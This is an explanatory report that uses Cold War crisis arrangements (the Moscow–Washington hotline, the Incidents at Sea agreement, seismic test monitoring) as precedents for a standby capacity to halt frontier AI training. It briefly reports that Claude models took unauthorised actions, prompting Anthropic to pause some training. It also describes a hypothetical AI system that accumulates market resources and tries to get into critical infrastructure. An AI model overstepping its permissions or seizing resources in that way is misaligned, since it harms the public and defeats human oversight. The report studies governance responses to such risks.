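# Cold War crisis agreements as precedents for a standby capacity to halt AI

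## What a standby halt arrangement is, and which precedents are invoked

A standby halt arrangement is a set of technical, legal and institutional means for stopping the training of more capable AI systems. Governments would build it in advance and use it only if they decided to stop. Nobody has built one. Some researchers and officials want the United States, China and other states to begin now, because chip registers, inspection rights and legal powers could take years to put in place, and governments would not have that long in an emergency.

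The natural comparisons for a standby capacity to halt AI are arrangements that rivals made during the Cold War to prepare for trouble together: the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement on the conduct of warships, and the seismic monitoring of nuclear tests. How well they apply to AI depends on what a halt would stop.

### Training runs and the chips behind them

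A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. Thousands of chips repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model for weeks or months, until it performs better on its training data. Developers call their processing capacity compute, and they measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or product of two numbers. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that the largest known run as of mid-2026, which produced Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take nearly five months on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a reasonable estimate for that chip.

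The compute used to train the most capable language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Developers can't keep lengthening training runs, which Epoch AI estimates stop making economic sense after about nine months, so they build bigger data centres. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. One recent record-holder, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of some 700,000 H100 chips, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost around $35 billion. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

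Proposals for a halt start with chips mostly because large numbers of them are hard to hide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives four reasons for controlling AI through compute: outsiders can detect chips in large numbers, advanced training needs many of them, they can be counted, and a few firms dominate their supply. It also lists what could undo this control. Better algorithms may cut the compute that a dangerous system needs, developers may spread a training run over many small sites, and more countries may learn to make the chips.

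What counts as a frontier training run also changes. OpenAI's GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size every month. A limit that once covered only frontier models would, a few years later, cover a great deal of ordinary work.

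Companies also use their training chips for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that inference takes 44% of OpenAI's compute, and says that one very large training run would have tied up about half of the company's chips for three months. An inspector who counts the chips in a building therefore learns how much training could happen there, but very little about whether any is happening.

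### What a halt is, and what it leaves running

A halt is a coordinated stop to the training of more capable frontier AI systems, while the AI that people already use keeps working. It differs from the "kill switches" that software firms have begun to sell. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator stop a single request, one AI agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that the agent needs. This switch is designed for deployed agents that misbehave and would not stop a training run.

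A halt also differs from a permanent ban because the parties expect it to end. The researchers who argue for a halt want it to last until developers can show that more capable systems are safe, which the researchers think might take decades. A halt that long would feel much like a ban to an AI company, but unlike a ban, it needs a way to decide when work may resume and to let it resume. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) therefore lists reversibility among the things the designers of a halt must consider.

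### The off switch

These proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on catastrophic risk from AI. MIRI calls an international standby halt arrangement the off switch. Barnett and Scher define it as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down sufficiently dangerous AI projects worldwide if someone judges that necessary. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their agenda, the infrastructure would be used to "monitor, evaluate, and, if necessary, enforce restrictions on frontier AI development". Monitoring means knowing where the chips are and what they are doing. Evaluation means judging whether a given system or project is dangerous enough to act on. Enforcement, the part that the word "switch" brings to mind, depends on the other two.

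Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told Canadian parliamentarians that building an off switch means having the capability to halt AI if the political will appears, not shutting down all AI development. The name misleads some listeners, and Bourgon said in the same testimony, available on openparliament.ca, that "branding is hard". Even after a halt, MIRI expects many uses of AI to continue, such as narrow systems for problems in biology and medicine.

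MIRI's halt covers the deployment of dangerous systems as well as training. Barnett and colleagues separate three capacities that governments might want: restricting training, inference, and post-training, which is the further tuning of a model after its main run. Which one matters depends on timing, because a stop to new training comes too late for a dangerous model that already exists. In that case, governments have to control who may run it.

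Barnett and Scher picture the switch as having levels, from a short pause of months to years up to a moratorium of years or decades. They leave open who would hold it, but mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as candidates. They also list as an open question whether an American president could lawfully halt AI development tomorrow. In May 2025 they conceded that plans for an off switch still lacked a concrete goal. MIRI has since sketched a model international agreement, according to Bourgon, but much of the off switch is still unspecified.

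### A channel, a set of eyes and a brake

"Standby capacity" can mean at least three things, and a government can have any one of them without the others.

A standby halt arrangement can mean a channel for messages, through which one government warns another or asks what is happening. The United States and China agreed to set one up for AI after their leaders met in Washington in September 2026, according to Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, called it "nuclear-hotline-style" in its headline and quoted both governments' announcements. The quoted Chinese sentence refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents" (short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term), and neither mentions training.

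A standby halt arrangement can mean a system for seeing what the other side does. Arms controllers call this verification, which is gathering and judging evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement. Some of that evidence comes from national technical means, a state's own instruments for watching others from outside their territory, such as satellites and seismometers. The rest requires the observed state to cooperate by admitting inspectors or hosting sensors. For AI, Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres faced no technological hurdle. Chips that report their own location remotely did not yet exist, even as working prototypes.

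A standby halt can also mean a way to stop the other side, or to stop everyone at once. Any government can cut the power to a data centre on its own soil, but stopping one in another country takes other means. One design is a chip that runs only with a valid licence, so that whoever issues the licences can let them lapse. Axios traces this idea to a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Another option is to stop making new chips. Barnett and colleagues note that advanced production is concentrated in dozens of plants, and that rival states could easily check whether those had shut down.

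### The three precedents

Barnett and Scher warn that there are "no perfect historical analogies" for an off switch, but offer the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances as examples. In both cases, states agreed to give something up. These agreements are more relevant to whether a halt is possible than to whether rivals will prepare for one while still competing. The Cold War arrangements are closer precedents for the second question.

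The hotline is a direct link between the American and Soviet governments "for use in time of emergency", and it carries only messages. The two sides signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy (1963) said its purpose was to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

The US Secretary of the Navy and the commander of the Soviet navy signed the Incidents at Sea agreement at the 1972 Moscow summit, after several years of ship collisions and mock attacks. It forbids simulated attacks on the other side's vessels, requires steps to avoid collisions, and provides for incidents to be reported through naval attachés. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) classes it as a confidence-building measure, meaning an agreed practice (such as notification or regular meetings) that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without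 reducing its forces. Of the three kinds of standby capacity, the agreement most resembles the channel, but the fit is poor because it consists mainly of rules about behaviour.

Seismic monitoring is one of the precedents for observation. In the summer of 1958, experts from the Soviet bloc and four Western countries met in Geneva to work out how instruments could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the meeting as in effect a conference between the USSR and the West. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, followed only in 1996. It is still not in force because nine of the ratifications it requires are missing, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The International Monitoring System, the worldwide network for verifying the ban, is operating nonetheless.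 *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the CTBTO, the body that prepares for the treaty, counts 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. China and the United States both host some of them.

Only the hotline resembles equipment kept on standby for an emergency, and even so the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) obliged each government to keep the link working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The naval rules applied every day, whenever the two fleets met. The United States and the Soviet Union were improving their sensors from about 1960, more than three decades before there was a full test ban to verify (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). Today's monitoring network operates provisionally, under a mandate set out in CTBTO (2025), so that it will be ready if the treaty ever enters into force. Governments that use an arrangement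 all the time gain practice and a record of each other's conduct. An AI halt would probably be an arrangement they had never used, so it would offer neither benefit.

Four questions bring out what each precedent can teach about AI.

1. What did the parties build before they needed it? Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI chips to begin soon, since it will only get harder with delay. It matters, then, whether Cold War rivals ever built ahead of a crisis or only in the wake of one.
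2. What did the arrangement oblige them to do while no crisis was under way? A promise that costs nothing in quiet years is easy to sign, and its survival is weak evidence that rivals would accept inspectors in their data centres.
3. Who could see whether they respected it? A captain can watch the ship across the water. A training run looks, from the road, much like a data centre answering customers' questions.
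4. Who could make the other side stop? The hotline, the naval rules and the seismometers gave neither superpower any such power over the other, so on the brake itself the Cold War record offers the least guidance.

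## Four readings of the precedents

Few people debating a standby capacity to halt AI cite the hotline, the naval rules or the seismometers. Most draw on other parts of the Cold War, such as missile treaties and nuclear deterrence, and some cite no history at all. Their positions still bear on the three precedents because each position depends on a view of what rivals who distrust each other can build together.

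Some want governments to build the capacity for a halt now and decide later whether to use it. A more cautious proposal would copy only the Cold War channel for messages between rivals. Sceptics of arms control expect fear of sabotage to restrain the rivals better than any agreement. Campaigners for an immediate halt worry that governments will prepare for one instead of carrying it out.

Citing the Cold War does not by itself commit a writer to any of these readings. In testimony to a US House committee, Beall (2025) urged America to "dominate" in AI and, a few lines later, held up the superpowers' retreat from nuclear war over Cuba as an example to follow.

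### Build now, decide later

A government commits to much less by agreeing to prepare for a halt than by agreeing to halt. Barnett and Scher rest much of their case for an off switch on this difference. They argue that a government could want the equipment without sharing their view of the danger, because the ability to monitor and restrict AI projects would also help against terrorists and the spread of dangerous models. Building the equipment also doesn't commit anyone to using it. The best example is the sensor network for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which operates although the treaty is not in force.

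Malo Bourgon of MIRI made a related argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee in November 2025. When a member asked whether governments should stop AI development until they had robust rules, Bourgon called this a coordination problem, because a country that slows down alone doesn't stop others from building the dangerous system (House of Commons of Canada, *ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2025). He wanted countries to agree on which frontiers to leave alone, and said governments could restrict the specialised chips and enormous data centres that the race depends on. He also conceded, in an answer published on openparliament.ca, that the political will for such an agreement is missing, which he sees as a reason to start by building the capability to halt.

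The argument also depends on time. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and nearly two more to enter into force. If an American president first takes the danger seriously during an emergency, officials will have to use instruments they already trust, such as satellites, spies, inspectors and export records. Some supporters of preparation conclude that the most useful work now is on tools that could be ready within weeks. A rough interim deal might then gain about three months, and more elaborate machinery, such as chips that can prove what they have computed, could follow with the money that an emergency releases. This programme is more modest than MIRI's, and it draws more on the crisis itself than on the agreements that came afterwards.

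Support for preparation grew quickly in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints it in full. The 1,224 signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among the signers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. A week later Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, added his support (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

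By one count, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. But they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Some signers described something very close to a standby arrangement. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted the capacity for verifiable international coordination built urgently, and added, "Maybe we never need to use it." His colleague Dean Ball thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The hotline and the naval agreement also began with two parties.

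Anthropic had set out its own position in June in *When AI builds itself*, which concerns recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor without human help. The company thought it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to slow down or pause itself if the other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. It made no commitment to stop alone. One company could do that immediately, it wrote, but doing so would mainly change who was in front.

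A pause would require several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop on the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Anthropic conceded that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that the inputs to training have many other uses, and that anyone who continued in secret could take the lead.

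Anthropic cited as a precedent the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. A speaker in the British House of Lords, quoted by Parallel Parliament (2026), similarly cited a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention to argue that rivals have reached agreements in times as turbulent as these. Such treaties are good evidence that hostile governments can accept inspectors, but weaker evidence for building the capacity to halt AI first and deciding later whether to use it, because the missile inspectors arrived only after both governments had decided to scrap the missiles. Anthropic also noted that such verification regimes took decades to build, and thought that AI would not allow that much time.

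By September, Claude models had taken unauthorised actions and Anthropic had paused work in some training environments while it installed real-time monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company now called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wanted predictable pacing across the whole frontier instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". The episode showed that a developer can choose to stop part of its own training. Coordinating a stop with competitors is harder, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no lab felt able to slow down alone.

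Barnett and Scher acknowledge two ways AI differs from the technologies that states have restricted before. Most of those technologies offered modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be extremely useful, economically and militarily, right up to the point where progress has to stop. Monitoring may also have to be more intrusive, because the data centres needed for dangerous work also do a great deal of harmless work. The Internet Governance Project (2026) raised a more political objection in its response to Anthropic. Its members had once promoted a neutral international body for attributing cyberattacks, and they learned that the obstacle was rival states' unwillingness to commit, rather than uncertainty about what to build. The group expects the same problem with any AI institution that requires governments to share data and perhaps give up an advantage.

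### A channel and no more

A link for messages requires much less of governments than inspections do. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, builds directly on the Cold War agreements in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). Ruhl suggests that Washington and Beijing either set up a dedicated link for AI emergencies or agree to discuss them over the links they already have. The two publicly known links are a hotline established in 1998 and a military telephone link added in 2008.

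Ruhl gives two examples of how the governments might use it. In one, an American autonomous weapon malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants Chinese commanders to know that the weapon's actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that an AI system trained in a third country has begun to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and is trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. The two governments might then have only minutes to act together. The second case is close to the emergencies that worry MIRI.

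Ruhl's precedents include the 1963 hotline and the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of accidents with nuclear weapons and of planned missile launches. He proposes an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" with a similar clause, under which each country would notify the other of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. When he wrote, a 2023 executive order required American developers to report such runs to their own government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

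Notifying each other of training runs would require more of the two governments than an emergency telephone does. Each would have to find out what its own companies were doing, and they would have to agree on what counts as a major run, as they would for any later halt. Missile launch notices are a weaker precedent than they seem, because the other side's radars and satellites can detect a launch that a government fails to announce. Failing to announce a training run may carry no such risk of exposure, in which case each government would have to rely on the other's honesty.

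The political case for the proposal is stronger. Ruhl points out that the governments could agree to it without immediately addressing sensitive issues such as American export controls on advanced chips. Similar ideas have support in both countries. The US National Security Commission on AI suggested an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has cited the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the rivalry. A channel also gives neither country power over the other's data centres. If rivals accepted the hotline and the naval rules because of that restraint, a plan that adds a shared means of halting AI loses that advantage.

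Ruhl presents a hotline as one layer of defence, alongside measures that prevent accidents, and doesn't argue against shared means of stopping AI. "No more" is inferred from what the Cold War arrangements left out. That inference is open to doubt, because the superpowers may have left a halting mechanism out of the hotline only because nobody needed one there.

Ruhl admits that even the modest version has a weakness, because Chinese leaders have ignored crisis links before, including when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. He sees this as a reason for the two governments to build a shared habit of using them. The AI incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 will test whether they can. Even a well-used link would not be enough for a halt, because one president could ask the other to stop a training run and be told that it had stopped, but would have no way to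 check.

### Deterrence in place of agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies a different Cold War lesson to AI, that fear restrained the superpowers more than promises did. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call a voluntary moratorium "more an aspiration than a viable plan" because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking and autonomous operation, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on.

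"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Its term for this is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A country that raced to build superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger its rivals if it lost control of the system, and also if it kept control, because it could then dominate them. The rivals therefore have a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has less reason to start.

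The attacks could grow in severity. Spies would first find out what the project was doing. Insiders could then tamper with the model or its training data, while hackers quietly degraded the training so that the finished system performed worse than its builders expected. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If covert methods failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. Putting the chips underground would offer little protection, they argue, because construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.

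Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this situation largely exists already and that governments should now keep it stable. They recommend that rivals explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into them. These measures need communication and observation, so a hotline and sensors would still be useful to someone who accepts their argument. They disagree with MIRI about who should control the capacity to halt AI. MIRI wants states to hold it jointly and use it by agreement, while under deterrence each state keeps its own capacity to halt the other's AI development.

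Their criticism also applies less to a standby halt arrangement than to a bare promise to stop, because much of what an off switch would supply is verification. If engineers can build it, the remaining half of the case against a moratorium is that armed forces want dangerous capabilities, which better instruments would not change.

Barnett and Scher reply that deterrence by sabotage needs rare conditions. Security at AI projects must be strong enough to keep models from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see inside and interfere. Rivals must also be able to notice a dangerous project and disable it before it gives its owner a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably do this while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that this may not last. They judge the risk of war to be high under mutual sabotage and low under an off switch. They also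 suggest that the two schemes might converge, since reliable sabotage could require the same close monitoring as an agreed halt.

The political scientist Karl Mueller raises further problems in his contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research organisation RAND. The threat of war may well deter a missile strike on American data centres, but it is much less likely to deter untraceable sabotage. A country that was losing the race might also gladly accept damage to its own AI industry in exchange for damage to the leader's. Mueller observes that the American AI industry is already difficult to attack effectively because it is large and varied, which counts against the claim that sabotage is easy. He adds that deliberately leaving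 it vulnerable to reassure China would be hard both physically and politically. Mueller takes deterrence seriously, but he also recommends talks between the two governments on reducing AI risks.

Another chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues bears more directly on the precedents, because it explains why some technologies are easier to control than others. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this depends on whether an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely it is used in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships. Nuclear power is harder to separate from nuclear weapons, but it occupies a small niche, so a country can admit inspectors to a reactor without revealing much about its tanks or aircraft. AI is difficult to control on both counts, because its military and civilian forms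 look alike and it is spreading throughout the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspection thorough enough to be useful would expose secrets that no government will give up.

By this standard the naval agreement is a poor guide to AI, because ships are among the most visible military technologies. AI inspectors may also lack an advantage of seismometers, which can record an underground explosion without revealing how the bomb was made.

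Vaynman and Volpe do see a way out of the dead zone. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed their intercontinental missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Governments made those choices for other reasons, but Vaynman and Volpe suggest that a "cartel" of leading states and companies could do something similar on purpose, by giving military AI distinct hardware or verifiable markers. However, the cartel would regulate how armed forces use AI but not the training of frontier models.

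Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about inspection because they assume that inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for use. An inspector checking a halt would only need to establish that large numbers of chips are not training anything. Barnett and colleagues think that counting chips and inspecting data centres would do much to establish this. The two camps also disagree about supply. Vaynman and Volpe write that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised factories, and they cite the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek despite American export controls. MIRI's plans rely on the small number of plants that make advanced chips. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that controls on chips fail to keep a determined country from building capable models, but it is weaker evidence about whether governments that wanted to stop could count the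 chips they have.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was similarly sceptical of Anthropic's proposal. It called the proposal an "extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argued that the AI race can't slow down.

### Standby as delay

People who want a halt now have reason to be uneasy about preparing for one later. Campaigners for an immediate pause, such as members of the group PauseAI, argue that even a later pause depends on demanding one today, and that waiting for the last safe moment is reckless because nobody can be sure of recognising it. Some charge more harshly that conditional support for a future pause gives people in the industry permission to keep building in the meantime. PauseAI does favour building the means to pause, but it objects to leaving them unused.

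Nate Soares of MIRI made a related complaint about "Pacing the Frontier". As Zvi reported, Soares found the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but accused it of "softpedaling". If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He objected in particular to the promise of time to "develop security measures", which he thought would leave readers feeling that ordinary techniques could handle the problem. The campaigners have a similar fear, that a public that believes the experts are getting ready may stop asking them to decide. Soares's own institute proposed the off switch, so he is objecting to reassuring language, not to preparation itself.

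The make-up of the coalition gives some support to this worry. One OpenAI signer wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping" and would fight to ensure that no pause lasted forever. Another, Leo Gao, wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down". Both could sign because the statement left the decision open. Its broad support made it influential, but is therefore little evidence that its supporters would agree to a halt when the time came. Anthropic's position raises the same doubt, because the company made its own pause depend on verification systems that nobody has built yet.

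Delay could also make stopping harder. Hendrycks and colleagues, who have no sympathy for a moratorium, warn that economies may become so dependent on AI that "the cost of pressing the off switch" becomes prohibitive. They mean switching off AI that people already rely on, whereas a halt to training would leave that AI running. But companies and governments that depend on today's models will probably want better ones, and each year of progress adds to the number of people who would lose something from a halt.

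Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, doubts that stopping early would help. He accepts that a pause today might make a later one more likely, but it might also make one less likely if people saw that nothing useful came of it. He thinks almost nothing useful would have come of pausing shortly after GPT-4. Bourgon would reply that no government is ready to halt, so preparation isn't displacing a decision anyone was about to make. That was a fair description in November 2025, but the argument becomes less convincing as support for a halt grows, because political effort spent on instruments could by then go towards the halt itself.

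### Where the readings part

These positions rest on different hopes and fears about AI, but they also make different factual claims, which history and engineering can partly settle.

The first reading concerns the 1963 hotline, which supports the case for a channel only if it influenced what leaders did in a crisis, beyond carrying their messages faster. The Incidents at Sea agreement raises a similar question: did the two navies behave better because of the rules, or would they have become more careful anyway? If the rules improved their behavior, rivals can gain a good deal from agreements that leave their forces intact, which strengthens the case for modest steps.

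The history of seismic monitoring matters most to supporters of building the capacity first and campaigners for an immediate halt. Better detection may have brought a test ban closer, but arguments over detection may equally have given governments an excuse to delay one.

The claims about AI are harder to test because the arrangements don't exist yet. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that outsiders could check a limit on AI without learning secrets, while MIRI's researchers think a halt would be different because chips are visible. Even if a halt can be checked, no one has yet shown that a means of stopping AI could stand unused for years without giving one side an advantage or tempting someone to use it early. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave each state with its own means of stopping AI. It is also unclear whether the United States and China would accept any of these arrangements, and on what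 terms.

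## The 1963 hotline: did a channel for messages restrain anyone?

Anyone who wants to copy only the Cold War message channel has to show that it affected what leaders did. The Moscow–Washington hotline is the best case to study because the two governments have kept it running since 1963 and the United States has declassified every message sent over it during one dangerous week.

### Half a day to deliver a letter

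On 26 October 1962, while the US Navy was stopping ships on their way to Cuba, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a long letter offering to ship no more arms to the island if the United States promised not to invade it. According to the State Department's text, reproduced in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a messenger delivered the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. local time, and the State Department passed it to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* puts the delivery at 9:43 a.m. Washington time, which makes the delay about eleven and a half hours. Translation took some of that time, so a faster line alone would not have removed the whole delay.

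Both governments improvised ways to communicate. The Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a Western Union messenger to collect its telegrams, and at one point Khrushchev answered Kennedy over Radio Moscow to save time. On the day of the letter, the KGB's station chief in Washington took an American television reporter, John Scali, to lunch and suggested a similar bargain. Kennedy's advisers took the lunch and the letter for a coordinated offer, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the station chief was acting on his own. A link that carried only the leaders' own words would have made that mistake less likely, though faster messages alone would not have prevented it.

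The strategist Thomas Schelling had suggested such a link in 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* records that both governments included better communication between leaders in their disarmament proposals in the spring and summer of 1962, but the Soviet version was part of a larger programme that Moscow would not break up. After the crisis, on 12 December 1962, the United States submitted a working paper to the disarmament conference in Geneva that listed several measures against accidental war, including the link, and invited governments to adopt them singly or together. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), the Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. The two sides signed the agreement on 20 June, and the link was working by 30 August, less than nine months after the working paper.

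A hotline proposal that had gone nowhere for four years became a working system within months of the Cuban missile crisis. This gives some support to those who want plans for an AI halt written early, though a telegraph link is a much smaller project than a register of the world's AI chips.

### A teleprinter at each end

The 1963 hotline joined two sets of teleprinters, machines that print out whatever someone types at the far end of a telegraph line. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012) explains that it had no telephone, although popular culture put a red one on the president's desk and even an official history, the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes it as a telephone link. The governments chose text over speech, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, because leaders on a telephone would have relied too heavily on hurried interpreting. A spontaneous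 remark might also have caused the kind of misunderstanding they wanted to avoid. Text gave the recipient time to read carefully before answering.

The memorandum of 20 June has three short paragraphs and an annex containing the engineering details. The Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, reproduces the annex in full. Messages travelled along a cable circuit from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier let the operators coordinate their work and served as a backup if the cable failed. In 1965 a Finnish farmer cut the cable while ploughing.

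Each leader wrote in his own language and left the translation to the other side. The Pentagon therefore needed teleprinters that printed Russian, and the Kremlin needed ones that printed English. Each government gave the other four sets free of charge, with a year's spare parts, tools and manuals.

Encryption was more delicate, because neither superpower wanted to show the other how it protected its secrets. The United States sold the Soviet Union four sets of encoding machines for the Moscow end. The machines used keying tapes, which supply the characters that scramble and unscramble a message. Each government prepared the tapes for the messages it would send and delivered them to the other through an embassy. Because the keys were made only for this link, they revealed nothing about the ciphers that either government used elsewhere.

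Each government named an agency to maintain the part of the hotline on its own territory, and there were no joint staff or inspectors. The Soviet Union paid to lease the line from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the stretch from Washington to London, and they split the cost of the middle. On the first day, the American operators tested every key by sending a sentence about a quick brown fox, followed by the ten digits. Moscow sent back a test in Russian. Operators have tested the link every day since it opened.

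### Why both governments could sign

The hotline was cheap, and the annex treated the two sides almost identically. Neither side learned anything about the other's forces from it. It also needed no verification, because if one government stopped operating its end, the other would notice at the next day's test.

Above all, the memorandum contains no promise of restraint. It required each government only to keep the line working and take messages promptly to its leader, who remained free to ignore a message, lie in reply or never send one. In a working paper quoted by FAS, the Americans saw no need to define in advance the emergencies in which leaders might use the link, and thought that using it for other matters would do no harm.

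In quiet years, the hotline required the superpowers to do some maintenance. They have done it reliably for decades, which is evidence that rivals can maintain shared equipment through long periods of hostility. But an arrangement to halt AI would have none of the features that made the hotline agreement easy to sign.

Kennedy called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow. The partial test ban followed within weeks, though it had its own long history.

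### Twenty messages in June 1967

The hotline carried nothing important for almost four years. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the 1967 war identifies the first substantive message as one from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on 5 June of that year. Before then the two sides had exchanged New Year greetings, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, though the Arms Control Association reports that the United States also used the line when Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963.

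War had broken out that morning between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Washington supported Israel, Moscow supported Egypt and Syria, and each feared that its friends would drag it into a fight with the other. Neither had used the hotline as tension built in the preceding weeks. In his message, which arrived at 7:59 a.m. Washington time, Kosygin asked President Johnson to use his influence on Israel. Johnson replied about an hour later. The two leaders had exchanged twenty messages by the time the war ended on 10 June.

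Nobody had much practice with the hotline in the first hours. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, found that the American terminal was in his own building, the Pentagon, and had the line extended to the White House. The American operators asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address Kosygin and were told "Comrade Kosygin", so Johnson's first message began that way. The Soviet ambassador, who was at the Moscow end, later said that his colleagues had wondered whether the president was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, an American ambassador who sat with Johnson during the crisis, told this story in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, which is the best account of the exchange from inside the White House.

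Thompson also described confusion on the Soviet side. On 6 June Johnson proposed that Moscow support a ceasefire with a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. Meanwhile, the Soviet delegate at the United Nations accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal, which was worse for Moscow's allies than what Washington would probably have accepted. The hotline had not helped Kosygin keep up with his own delegate. A similar problem could arise with AI if a president had to answer urgent questions about a training run before finding out what an American or Chinese company was doing.

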